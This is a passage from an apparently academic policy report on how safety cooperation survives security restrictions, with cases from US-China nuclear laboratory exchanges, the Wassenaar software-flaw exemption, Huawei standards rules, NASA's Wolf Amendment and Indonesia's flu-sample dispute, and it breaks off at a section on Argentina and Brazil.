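In the same month as the demonstration, the House of Representatives created a committee to investigate technology transfers to China. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* dates the vote to 18 June 1998. The inquiry, led by the Republican Christopher Cox, began as a dispute about export controls. Two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had launched their satellites on Chinese rockets, and the committee examined whether they had helped China improve its rockets and therefore its missiles. Both companies later paid fines.

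In October 1998 the committee extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 an informant had given the Central Intelligence Agency an official Chinese document containing design information on the W-88, the most advanced American warhead. The agency later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant, but its analysts still judged the American design information genuine.

The U.S. House Select Committee had five Republican and four Democratic members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Cox Panel Charges China With Extensive Nuclear Espionage*, and it published a declassified report on 25 May 1999. The report's chapter on warheads, *PRC Theft of U.S. Thermonuclear Warhead Design Information* (1999), accuses China of stealing secrets about seven American warheads. It also says that Chinese spies had "almost certainly" penetrated the laboratories and were still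 there. The committee thought China had pieced its knowledge together from espionage, published papers and "extensive interactions" with laboratory scientists.

In a passage quoted by Di Capua (1999) in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, the Cox committee acknowledged that the exchanges were supposed to cover only technical arms control and the accounting of materials. But it objected that visits let Chinese scientists meet Americans outside the official sessions and identify people worth approaching. If that is the danger, choosing a harmless topic does not reduce it.

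On 6 March 1999, before the public report appeared, the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The judge apologised to him, and the newspaper later admitted that it had not been sceptical enough of its government sources. Hecker nevertheless considers Lee's security violations egregious.

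In September 1999 Congress voted to create a separate agency within the Energy Department to run the weapons programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a history of the affair. Judged by legislative action, the committee persuaded its audience more fully than either government has in the disputes over chips and minerals.

The laboratory exchanges stopped that year. American agencies and members of Congress strongly discouraged contact, but according to Hecker, the Chinese government formally ended it by breaking off relations with the Energy Department's laboratories.

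Critics soon challenged the report. Marco Di Capua replied that managers at the Livermore laboratory had recognised the risk of losing secrets from the start and had taken steps to control it, none of which the committee discussed. Wolfgang Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, objected that the committee had not weighed losses against benefits and had offered no evidence that documents containing detailed warhead designs had changed hands. Both contributed to a Stanford volume of criticism by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), and both had an interest in the matter, since Di Capua worked at Livermore and Panofsky had been building scientific ties with China since 1972.

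A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah, which had less at stake, concluded that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage and that this had probably sped up parts of its programme. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also asked for a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts because of their possible value for safety. Hecker writes that the government, and Congress in particular, ignored that advice.

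### Two words in a letter

Other contacts continued. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American civilian reactors, kept working with its Chinese counterparts, and one of its commissioners visited China in the spring of 2001. The Chinese weapons academy stopped dealing with the American laboratories, including Los Alamos, but its scientists still met American academics such as the Stanford political scientist John Lewis and a committee of the National Academies.

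By late 2003 relations between the American and Chinese governments were unusually good, and officials on both sides wanted the laboratories to resume cooperation. In January 2004 Hecker met Hu Side, a former head of the weapons academy, in Beijing. Hu was in favour, but he needed a formal letter from a senior American official to General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's warhead research. Linton Brooks, who ran the new American nuclear weapons agency, had already written one. Qian wanted it to add that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial.

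Brooks could get his colleagues to agree to describe the exchanges as "legal" but not as "mutually beneficial", because they believed after the Cox Report that only China had gained. He tried several times in 2005 and 2006, and finally told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it. Barack Obama said during his 2008 campaign that he supported resuming the exchanges, but his administration would not put the two conditions in writing either.

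Hu explained to Hecker that Qian would not give way on the wording of the letter because it was a matter of personal honour. Most Chinese people had known little about their country's weapons programme until their newspapers reported the American accusations. Many then concluded that the programme's celebrated pioneers had relied on stolen designs, and even the scientists' relatives and friends seemed to believe it. The government held a gala and gave the scientists medals.

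The 2004 episode is the best evidence in these cases that a security framing can outlast the circumstances that produced it. Neither side's interests prevented an exchange, and the American government was prepared to accept the security risk, but it would not contradict a story that its own supporters believed. Cox still had high standing in the president's party, which made it harder to admit the story was wrong.

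However, almost everything known about Qian's motives comes through Hecker, who wanted the programme back. The weapons academy may also have had little use for what Washington was willing to discuss. Hu told Hecker that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear materials and related tasks. The academy was much more interested in basic science, which the State Department had ruled out ten years earlier.

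Cooperation resumed with the civilian institutes instead. In 2005 Los Alamos led a second demonstration at the institute near Beijing, and Brooks attended the opening ceremony. Before the 2008 Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved the protection of radioactive material at 11 facilities and removed thousands of radiation sources from other sites. In *Ten Years of Successful Bilateral Cooperation on Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (2015), Peterson, Therios and other officials and scientists from both countries celebrated the results. The weapons laboratories still had no programme of their own. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) reports that the physicist Hui Zhang called for their programme to be revived, starting with less sensitive activities.

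Some of this help probably reached the weapons academy indirectly, through China's civilian institute, and Hecker believes that security improved at all Chinese nuclear sites as a result. He cannot be sure how much, because the break of 1999 ended the Americans' direct view of the military sites and the weapons programme. The break did little to isolate China, whose weapons scientists had been working with Russia's since the early 1990s, mainly on science relevant to weapons, and were still doing so in 2020.

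Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005 and rebuilt part of the exchange there. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) summarises the work between 2014 and 2020, which included security against nuclear and radiological terrorism. Many of the Chinese participants came from the weapons academy's institute in Beijing. From 2013 their government severely restricted their foreign travel, so most meetings took place in China until the pandemic interrupted them.

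### The nuclear security centre near Beijing

The largest product of the civilian cooperation is a training centre in Beijing's Fangshan District. In January 2011 the American and Chinese governments signed an agreement to establish it, and it opened in March 2016. According to Thorpe, a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, it trains people from across the Asia-Pacific to test security equipment, detect intruders and stop smugglers. China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center runs it.

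Two years after the opening, the Trump administration heavily restricted civilian nuclear exports to China. Pan reports that officials cited theft and possible military use, and had some grounds for concern. The Justice Department had accused Chinese hackers of breaking into Westinghouse, an American reactor company, while the company was negotiating to sell its technology to China legally. U.S. officials also suspected that floating power plants under development in China could help its navy. The restrictions ended a plan by Bill Gates's company TerraPower to build its first reactor in China.

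Official contact on nuclear security has since lapsed, which NTI (2026) attributes to strategic competition. Thorpe adds that once relations deteriorate, meeting may hurt officials politically even when the subject is unrelated to the dispute. The pessimistic account predicts this linkage, but Thorpe is making a general observation and doesn't cite any cancelled meeting.

Private experts still meet. On 28 and 29 July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations held a Track 2 dialogue at the centre, one of several since 2018. Participants discussed security rules for small reactors, and both delegations insisted that militaries should never strike nuclear facilities. They also discussed AI, which might help to track nuclear material but could make cyberattacks on plants more dangerous. They agreed, without binding either government, that humans should remain involved whenever nuclear facilities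 use AI to make decisions, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency should have the money and authority to govern the use of AI in nuclear security.

Congressional committees have revived the old accusation. The Washington Times (2025) reported that an investigation they led had found about 4,350 papers, published over two years, that received Energy Department funding or support and involved Chinese institutes. The committees linked about half of them to China's defence research and industry. Hecker thinks their report sounds alarmingly like Cox's.

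### Framing, espionage and complexity

The four indicators moved differently in each case:

| Case | Participants | Topics | Technical depth | Survival through a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Few | Coded locks | The basic principle, passed one way | Went ahead during the Berlin and Cuban crises |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Weapons specialists from both countries | Warhead safety and security | Sustained technical exchange, unclassified | Outlasted the Kosovo war |
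| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Few | Complex warhead safety excluded | No complex technology shared | No such exchange to test |
| China, weapons laboratories, 1994–99 | Grew to include civilian institutes | Cut back to arms control and non-proliferation | A working system with real nuclear material | Ended in 1999 and never resumed |
| China, civilian bodies, from 1999 | Regulators throughout; Energy Department laboratories again from about 2004 | Reactor safety, materials and radiation sources | Equipment at working sites and a joint centre | Regulators continued after 1999; official security contact later lapsed |
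| China, academics and private experts | Professors, retired officials and Chinese weapons analysts | Broad, now including AI | Joint analysis and discussion | Continued after 1999 and after official contact lapsed |

Espionage is a serious explanation for the break in 1999. The Jeremiah panel confirmed that China had obtained warhead secrets, and a government that suspects spies in its weapons laboratories has good reason to keep foreign visitors out, whatever the topic of their visit. This would also explain why the reactor regulators continued their exchanges, since they held no warhead designs.

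The timing fits less well. The energy secretary, whose department ran the exchanges, learned about the W-88 document in late 1995 and early 1996. The workshops began in 1996, joint projects followed in 1997, and the demonstration took place in 1998. The programme therefore grew for about three years while the department knew of the suspected theft. The difference in 1999 was that Congress and the public knew too. Legislators may still have been reacting to the facts rather than to Cox's presentation of them, because very few people had known those facts before.

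Technical complexity does not explain the break in exchanges, because technology for guarding nuclear material was successfully transferred to China both before and after it. Ding's theory better explains the lack of cooperation on warhead safety, which the Americans had kept off the agenda since 1994, well before the Cox Report. But politics was the more basic obstacle even there. Hecker had proposed building trust through basic science before moving on to warheads, much as Ding's theory recommends, and the State Department turned him down. China lacked the necessary contacts partly because American officials would not allow them to develop.

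The civilian work after 2004 supports Ding in another way. Chinese safeguards specialists had been training at American laboratories since the mid-1980s. Sun Zuxun, one of the first Chinese researchers to work at Los Alamos, later ran the institute that hosted the 1998 demonstration. When cooperation became politically possible again, the civilian specialists already knew each other, and neither government found their subject embarrassing. The weapons scientists also knew each other, but before resuming cooperation they would have needed an American official to sign a letter saying that their earlier work had been worthwhile.

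## Safety exceptions within security restrictions

The nuclear exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories depended on officials, who could narrow them, end them or refuse to add a phrase to a letter. A written rule might protect safety work better, because specialists could rely on it without seeking approval for each meeting. A safety exception is a provision or settled practice that lets safety work continue under an otherwise restrictive security policy. Outside the nuclear field, some of the best-documented examples concern software flaws, telecoms standards, spacecraft and flu viruses.

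### Software flaws and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which each member controls through its own laws. Its members include Russia but not China. In 2013 the group added controls relating to "intrusion software", roughly meaning programs that evade a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's commands. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the controls covered the systems that deliver and direct such programs and the technical knowledge needed to develop them.

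Defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Security researchers often prove that a flaw is real by writing code that exploits it, then send the code to whoever can repair the product. If that person is in another country, sending the code could count as an export and need a licence.

The bureau's May 2015 proposal to adopt the controls drew almost 300 comments. Many objected that the definitions covered too much, that licences would burden legitimate business, and that the control on knowledge could cripple research. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that Symantec and FireEye, two security companies, thought the definition covered some protective products that modify other software as an intruder might. The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal.

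American negotiators then went back to Wassenaar to change the text. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who took part, wrote in The Hill that they wanted to avoid disrupting the defence of the internet. In December 2017 the Wassenaar group published a note excluding from the controls technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Incident response means giving necessary information about an attack to those responsible for handling it. The group also exempted products that only deliver basic software updates, and aimed the remaining controls more precisely at malicious tools.

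Wassenaar works by consensus, so Russia had to accept this wording. It did so after American intelligence agencies had accused it of hacking to interfere in the 2016 presidential election. Hostility over cyberattacks did not prevent an agreement about repairing software, although the two governments only had to approve a text, not exchange anything themselves.

The American version, which the bureau published in October 2021, restricts knowledge less than tools. People can send technical details of a flaw to a Chinese ministry for repair without falling under these controls, because the note applies to every kind of recipient. The new licence exception does not allow them to send the ministry a controlled hacking tool, even to help it respond to an attack, though a private company in China can receive the tool for that purpose if no other restriction applies to it. The bureau also kept the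 right to ask for information about exempt exchanges to check that people were not abusing the note.

How often people rely on the exemption is hard to measure, because exchanges that need no licence produce no applications to count. The damage it was supposed to prevent is also uncertain. The United States had not adopted the 2013 wording in its own rules before the renegotiation, so the 300 comments were mostly predictions of harm, many from companies that would have had to pay for compliance.

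### Standards meetings with Huawei

The exemption for software flaws did not override the Entity List, so an American engineer could still need a licence to send unpublished details of a flaw to a listed company. The United States added Huawei to the list in May 2019. Huawei's engineers sat on many of the committees that write technical standards, which let one company's phone work on another's network. American engineers on the same committees risked breaking the law by explaining a proposal to them.

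The Bureau of Industry and Security noticed part of the problem and issued a temporary licence six days after the listing. It then widened the exception three times.

| Date | Restricted parties covered | What Americans could share |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | What they needed to develop 5G standards in a recognised body |
| June 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Low-level technology and software, in a standards organisation |
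| September 2022 | Everyone listed under the Entity List's main provision | Low-level technology and software, and some encryption technology, for standards meant for publication |
| July 2024 | All parties under the bureau's end-user controls | The same items, for standards already published or meant for publication |

The early versions failed because companies could not tell whom or what they covered. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), American firms stopped sharing information in international standards bodies because listed companies other than Huawei were taking part. Standards organisations began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings. One organisation told the bureau that its lawyers would probably forbid it to attend any meeting where a listed company might be present. Another warned that listed companies, if excluded, might not disclose security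 flaws they found.

The commenters wanted a wider exemption, so they had reason to exaggerate. But their evidence is stronger because the bureau accepted it, even though that meant admitting that its own rules had backfired. The evidence also supports one part of securitization theory's pessimistic prediction, that even low-risk exchanges stop. Here they stopped because the list was broad and company lawyers were cautious, though the officials who wrote the list had not intended to stop standards work.

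The bureau justified the exception with security language too. It called any obstacle to American participation in standards work "a national security threat", because other countries were racing to replace American influence with their own. It concluded that this threat far outweighed the risk of releasing low-level technology. American engineers therefore stayed in contact with Huawei mainly because Washington feared losing a competition with China. The relative-gains account can explain this, since staying out of standards work would have helped China more than taking part did.

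In 2024 the bureau removed qualifying releases for standards work from the export regulations instead of authorising them under those regulations. According to Fenwick's *U.S. Government Removes Export Control Barriers for U.S. Companies*, Americans no longer need a licence to release such information, even to representatives of embargoed countries. There is some evidence that companies used the earlier versions of the rule. One organisation reported that the 2022 version had reduced its compliance burden, and the law firm Gesmer Updegrove thought it allowed most standards bodies to admit listed companies as full participants.

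The 2024 rule's definition of a standard is broad enough to include AI safety, although the rule does not mention AI. The definition covers any document for common and repeated use that sets out rules, guidelines or technical characteristics for products or production methods. A shared format for reporting AI accidents would probably qualify. So would a procedure for testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities, because the definition includes "conformity assessment procedures", which check whether a product meets a standard. American and Chinese experts already sit on the main international committee for AI standards, which ISO and the IEC run jointly.

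Two conditions would limit what those experts could share. First, apart from some encryption technology, the rule covers only items that are not on the American control list or are on it only for anti-terrorism reasons. It would not cover design details of advanced chips, so a standard for safety features built into chips could be difficult to write together. Second, the standard must be public or meant for publication, so the rule would not cover two engineers privately discussing a near miss with no standard in mind. Sending an accident report in an agreed format might count as "applying" a standard, but the rule does not make this clear, and the companies' experience from 2019 to 2024 suggests that their lawyers would be cautious.

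### NASA, China and collision warnings

Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from working bilaterally with China. The ban, known as the Wolf Amendment after the congressman who wrote it, appears in spending bills. The version the House took up in January 2026 forbids NASA to use its money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" (Congressional Record, 2026). NASA cannot host official Chinese visitors either. According to Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL*, the ban generally permits projects that include other countries.

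To avoid collisions, spacecraft operators from rival states need to know each other's courses. The law has an exception that can cover this exchange. After consulting the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), NASA must certify that the activity poses "no risk" of giving China information with national or economic security implications, and that it will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has found directly involved in human rights violations. At least 30 days before the activity, NASA must send the certification to the FBI and to the committees that control its budget, along with the agenda, main participants, place and time.

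The best-documented use came in early 2021, when China's Tianwen-1 joined American spacecraft orbiting Mars. The Hill's *NASA, China exchanged information on Mars orbiters* reports that NASA sought congressional approval to obtain the Chinese orbital data. Steve Jurczyk, NASA's acting head, said the agency used the data to analyse the risk of a collision. China's space agency confirmed that it held working-level meetings and communications with NASA from January to March "to ensure the ..." of their craft, according to Click2Houston's *US, China consulted on safety as their crafts headed to Mars* (2021). Caixin Global's *China and US Exchange Mars Probes Data Despite Frosty Political Relations* (2021) reports that the chief designer of China's lunar programme had also acknowledged the exchange.

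The two agencies had already shared information in 2019 to help monitor a Chinese landing on the far side of the Moon. Sherman (2019), in *China and NASA Share Moon Landing Data*, called it the first cooperation since the ban but could not establish whether Congress had approved it, because the US government was partly shut down. The exchange was more about observing a landing than about safety, but it gave the agencies some practice in sharing information.

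A 30-day notice period suits a voyage to Mars, which takes months, but is too long for Earth orbit, where operators may have only days to react. Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, described the result at a conference in Sydney in October 2025. *Opening lines of communications for space safety*, from The Space Review, quotes him as saying that for political and legal reasons NASA's contact with its Chinese counterpart had been "extremely crude". NASA would send a note asking the Chinese not to move their satellite while it moved its own, and often got no reply. On one occasion the Chinese satellite moved anyway, but no harm resulted.

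The day before Drew spoke, China's space agency had for the first time warned NASA of a possible collision and offered to move its own satellite. The article *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision* links this to China's better tracking of objects in orbit and to the large satellite networks both countries are building. The wording of the American ban had not softened, so if the article is right, contact improved because China had more to lose and could detect possible collisions itself.

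Other dangers did not lead to direct contact. In late 2021, months after the Mars exchange, China complained to the United Nations that satellites from the American company SpaceX had passed dangerously close to its space station. The American government replied that China had never contacted it about the satellites and that they had posed no risk. Four years later, debris apparently damaged a Chinese spacecraft docked at the same station. The Space Review's *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years* reports that people called for SpaceX to rescue the astronauts, but the Chinese and American craft used different docking mechanisms, and adapting them would have raised fears about technology transfer. If the United States quietly offered help, China does not appear to have accepted it. The astronauts came home on another Chinese spacecraft.

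The ban does not closely follow how sensitive the information is. Dean Cheng, a China specialist who opposes its repeal, pointed out that the US Space Force can still warn China about objects approaching its station. A branch of the armed forces, with more secrets to protect, therefore has more freedom to send a safety warning than a civilian agency does. Rivalry alone does not explain this well. Cheng said the ban survives because "nobody wants to be seen as repealing it", which resembles the political penalty that securitization theory predicts.

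Pressure on the exception has since increased. Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates* describes February 2026 letters in which two senior members of Congress questioned whether NASA was obeying the ban and asked for records of its research awards. The ban also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which helped prepare the 2025 AI Action Plan. To run a bilateral AI safety project with Beijing, that office would need the same certification of "no risk", and a general discussion of accidents might not meet that standard.

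### Indonesia's flu viruses

Indonesia's dispute with the World Health Organization (WHO) began when it withheld safety information that it had previously shared freely. For about 50 years, countries had sent flu samples to laboratories working with the WHO, and the laboratories had analysed new viruses each year. This helped scientists track how the viruses were changing and helped companies make vaccines. In December 2006 Indonesia, which had the most human cases and deaths from the H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending samples.

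Indonesia had learned that the WHO network was passing Indonesian virus samples to Western pharmaceutical companies without the country's consent, which broke the WHO's guidelines. According to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and the WHO acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses. Companies then offered Indonesia vaccines at prices it said it could not afford for more than 220 million people.

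In *Haggling over viruses*, the political scientist Elbe (2010) argues that securitization made this dispute worse. In 2005 Barack Obama, then a new senator, and a colleague warned in the *New York Times* that bird flu could kill millions and threaten the security of governments around the world. A British government office compared the danger to terrorism. As fear spread, governments rushed to buy vaccines and antiviral drugs, which were in short supply. Poorer countries saw that they would probably get them last, and began to ask what they gained from sharing.

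The fear also made Indonesia's viruses valuable. Western governments needed samples to prepare their defences, so Indonesia could bargain with them. This closely resembles Beijing's use of rare earths, which also became more useful as leverage once buyers had described them as vital.

Elbe acknowledges the benefits of the security framing. More than 140 countries made pandemic plans, and donors pledged $2.7 billion and had paid out $1.5 billion of it. This fits the prediction that security status attracts attention and money. Most of the plans were national, however, and although H5N1 endangered people everywhere, the alarm that produced the plans also led governments to compete for scarce medicines instead of uniting.

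Elbe bases his causal claim on a single case, which he studied through documents and more than a dozen interviews. He concedes that the dispute had several causes. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, gained popularity by confronting the West, and some Indonesian officials thought she was using the issue to distract from other failures. She also accused the United States of wanting the viruses for biological weapons. *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests* emphasises material interests on both sides, since Indonesia wanted medicines and Western governments feared setting a precedent by giving in to "viral blackmail". Access to vaccines was also unequal regardless of how anyone described the issue. Elbe's argument is stronger as an explanation of the dispute's timing, because the sharing system had run for decades before the alarm over H5N1.

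Indonesia resumed some sharing in September 2007, but *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* describes the underlying dispute as unresolved at that point. The WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework settled it in 2011. Under the framework, countries that share flu viruses receive benefits through the WHO, including vaccines, antiviral drugs and help building their own factories. The framework addressed the grievance by offering benefits in return for cooperation, whereas an exception of the American kind would only have removed a legal obstacle to it.

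In *One world, one health*, an interview with infectious-disease researchers, Peiris calls the framework a start that has not fully solved the problem, and he and Horby both note that it applies only to influenza. Peiris also mentions that the WHO distributed vaccines to developing countries in the 2009 flu pandemic, but that was two years before the framework existed, so it is not evidence that the framework works. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* lists the framework among the precedents for sharing arrangements in the talks on a wider pandemic treaty. Indonesia and the Western governments were not military rivals, which probably made a bargain easier than it would be between the United States and China.

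### Ships and aircraft

Cold War navies and air traffic controllers worked with simpler rules. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement after their warships and aircraft had harassed each other at close range for years. The agreement set rules for how captains should signal and manoeuvre near the other side, and it banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships. It did not limit what either navy could build. Naval officers met each year to review incidents, and continued to meet after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

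In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The shootdown damaged relations, but it also led the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union to agree two years later on ways for their air traffic controllers to alert each other about an aircraft in difficulty over the North Pacific.

Sanctions on Russia contain similar provisions for civil aviation. The European Union banned exports of aircraft and parts to Russia in February 2022, but that July it allowed companies to provide technical assistance needed for standards work at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited ICAO as an example when it widened its own standards exception in 2024, because Russian and American regulators both take part in it. These provisions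 protect the writing of safety rules but do not give Russian airlines the parts they need to follow them.

### Conditions the exceptions share

These cases suggest four conditions that might help a safety exception to last: a narrow subject, a danger that both sides can see, little secret content, and a standing technical body that already brings the specialists together.

| Case | Narrow subject | Visible mutual danger | Little secret content | Standing technical body | Outcome |
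|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Yes | Yes | Partly, since spies can use an unrepaired flaw | Yes | Exempt since 2017; use unrecorded |
| Telecoms standards | Yes | Weak | Yes | Yes | Exempt, and widened three times |
| Spacecraft collisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | None between the two agencies | Used irregularly |
| Flu viruses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Broke down, then resumed under a bargain |
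| Incidents at sea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Annual naval review | Survived later crises |
| North Pacific flights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Air traffic control centres | Agreed after a disaster |

The flu case met all four conditions in 2006 and still broke down, so they are not enough to protect cooperation. Indonesia objected to who benefited, which none of the conditions covers. The telecoms exception became the broadest American one even though there was no strong mutual danger. It helped that many American companies were losing influence and could explain this to officials as a national security problem. Software companies lobbied similarly in 2015. By contrast, few American businesses lose money when a collision warning to China goes unanswered, and the ban on NASA has changed little in 15 years.

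Whether people use an exception once they have it seems to depend most on having a standing body. Standards committees and naval reviews met on a schedule, so taking part was routine. NASA and its Chinese counterpart relied on emails, which could go unanswered. Messages sent through the proposed US-China channel on AI incidents could also go unanswered.

Exceptions also came slowly. Wassenaar's members took four years to correct their wording, and the American version took another four. The standards exception reached its present form five years after Huawei's listing, and the flu dispute lasted more than four years. AI systems change a great deal in that time, so if governments write an exception only after a restriction has caused trouble, it could come too late for the models it was meant to cover.

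### The cases that left no record

Studying only the exceptions that exist is a poor way to learn why exceptions succeed. Where a government refused to make one, or a scientist decided not to ask, there is usually no regulation or press report to find, and nobody has counted these cases. Suppose that 100 security restrictions interrupt safety work and governments make exceptions to 20 of them. If 18 of the 20 concern narrow subjects, narrowness seems to explain the exceptions. But if 72 of the other 80 are equally narrow, governments make exceptions in 20 per cent of both narrow and broad cases, so narrowness makes no difference.

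Some of the features that seem to explain why exceptions survive can also be results of their survival. An exception looks narrow partly because officials cut everything controversial from it before approving it, and a technical body looks permanent because it has lasted. The people who describe these cases often want more exceptions, as did the companies that wrote to the Bureau of Industry and Security, so they have little reason to publicise an exchange that leaked secrets.

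Comparing requests within a single case avoids part of this bias, as does comparing topics within one pair of countries. The American cyber rule allows people to send a Chinese ministry information about a flaw but not a controlled tool. The standards rule covers work on public specifications, but the bureau's final definition leaves out the general discussions of emerging issues that some commenters had wanted to include. NASA obtained Chinese orbital data for Mars, but nobody arranged a joint rescue that might have exposed the design of a docking system. In each pair, the exchange that revealed less about technology went ahead. These comparisons are better evidence than the table that secrecy matters, but they come from only three cases, all American.

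The unanswered warnings about satellites are an exception to that pattern. The two agencies went years without a reliable way to reply to each other, although the law allowed NASA to seek permission to discuss a satellite's position. That information is hardly secret, since both countries track each other's spacecraft.

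## Cases in which a security framing was relaxed

A safety exception leaves the surrounding security policy in place. Governments can go further and stop treating an issue as an emergency, which securitization theorists call desecuritization. AI safety exchanges between the United States and China must wait for better relations only if desecuritization has to happen before specialists can work together. Cold War détente, the nuclear rapprochement between Argentina and Brazil, and Turkey's changing relations with Syria and Iran suggest that whether it has to come first depends on how deep the cooperation is.

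### Wæver's concept and Hansen's four forms

Ole Wæver introduced the term "desecuritization" in a 1995 essay, *Securitization and Desecuritization*. He objected to the assumption that more security is always better. Both secure and insecure countries face a threat, he argued, but only the secure ones have a response to it. He preferred a third condition, in which people no longer think about the issue in terms of security and governments bargain over it like any other.

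Officials can't relax a security framing just by announcing it. Hansen (2012), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, points out that a minister who declares that something is no longer a threat is still using the language of threats. She also argues that people come to see a rival as harmless partly by speaking of it and treating it as an ordinary partner, rather than beforehand. If she is right, some cooperation is part of relaxing the framing, and asking which comes first in general makes little sense. The dates of particular agreements can still show how much cooperation was possible at each stage.

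Hansen sorts the studies that followed Wæver's essay into four forms of desecuritization:

- Change through stabilisation: the conflict remains, but each side accepts the other as legitimate and moves more of their dealings out of the security sphere. West Germany's acceptance of the existing borders in eastern Europe is an example.
- Replacement: one issue leaves the security agenda while another joins it. Turkey stopped treating Syria and Iran as threats while it increasingly treated northern Iraq as one.
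- Rearticulation: a political settlement resolves the original grievance. Denmark and Germany, which had fought over their border region in the nineteenth century, settled the matter with a referendum in 1920 and later policies for the minorities on each side.
- Silencing: the issue drops out of public debate, along with the people it affects. After Sierra Leone's civil war, international agencies and their local partners classed female soldiers as victims, so the women missed out on funding that went to male fighters.

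These forms of desecuritization are ideal types, and a real case can combine several. Only rearticulation removes the reason for the conflict. After change through stabilisation, the old security framing can return whenever relations worsen. US-licensed sales of AI chips to China would be an example of change through stabilisation, if they count as desecuritization at all.

### Détente under export controls

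Wæver developed his idea by studying détente, the easing of tension between the Soviet and Western blocs, and above all Ostpolitik, West Germany's policy under Willy Brandt towards the communist East. Communist governments saw almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a danger to their survival, which gave them an excuse for repression. Brandt reasoned that they would allow more contact if they felt safer. Wæver quotes Brandt's formula of "stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome the status quo".

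Ostpolitik became possible with a change of government in 1969, when Willy Brandt became West Germany's first Social Democratic chancellor. He signed treaties with Moscow and Warsaw in 1970 and with East Germany in 1972. The opposition tried to remove him in April 1972 but fell two votes short, and his party gained votes in the election that November. These votes were a clearer test of whether the audience accepted desecuritization than most other attempts have had.

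Western controls on technology stayed in force throughout Ostpolitik. The United States and its allies had coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc since 1949 through CoCom, a committee in Paris, and West Germany remained a member. In 1969 Congress relaxed the American rules for ordinary goods but kept controls on goods with military value.

While these controls were in force, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. In one week of May 1972, they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement and agreements on science and technology, space, health and the environment. Under the space agreement, American and Soviet specialists designed a compatible docking system, which their crews used in July 1975 to join two spacecraft in orbit.

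The two governments therefore did not need to relax their supply-chain restrictions before working together on safety. But they had already eased tensions in much of the rest of their relationship. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev both wanted to limit nuclear arsenals, and Nixon was looking for a way out of the Vietnam War. So détente is good evidence that technology controls and safety cooperation can coexist, but weak evidence that cooperation can grow while the overall relationship worsens.

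According to Wæver, Western governments worried mainly about Soviet forces, while Eastern governments worried about unrest from below and so extended "security" to trade and culture. Much of their diplomacy in the 1970s and 1980s concerned where security ended and ordinary politics began. American and Chinese officials also have different fears. Washington cites China's military in its chip rules, while Xi Jinping warns of dependence on foreign technology, so each side would have to relax a different framing.

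Détente between the superpowers lasted about a decade. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter tightened technology controls. When Poland's communist government imposed martial law two years later, President Ronald Reagan let the agreements on space and on science and technology expire. The policy lasted longer in West Germany because the conservatives who returned to power in 1982 kept Brandt's treaties.

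Wæver concedes that détente did not directly cause the revolutions of 1989, but he thinks it helped to soften Eastern societies until their rulers lost the confidence to call for order. Hansen notes that Wæver's own writing from the late 1980s had treated the East–West conflict as one that governments could manage but not solve. Détente is also a poor test of Wæver's theory, because it inspired the theory it seems to confirm. *A dual history of securitisation*, a working paper on the Copenhagen School's origins, describes the theory as "almost" a rationalisation of Ostpolitik.

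### Argentina and Brazil

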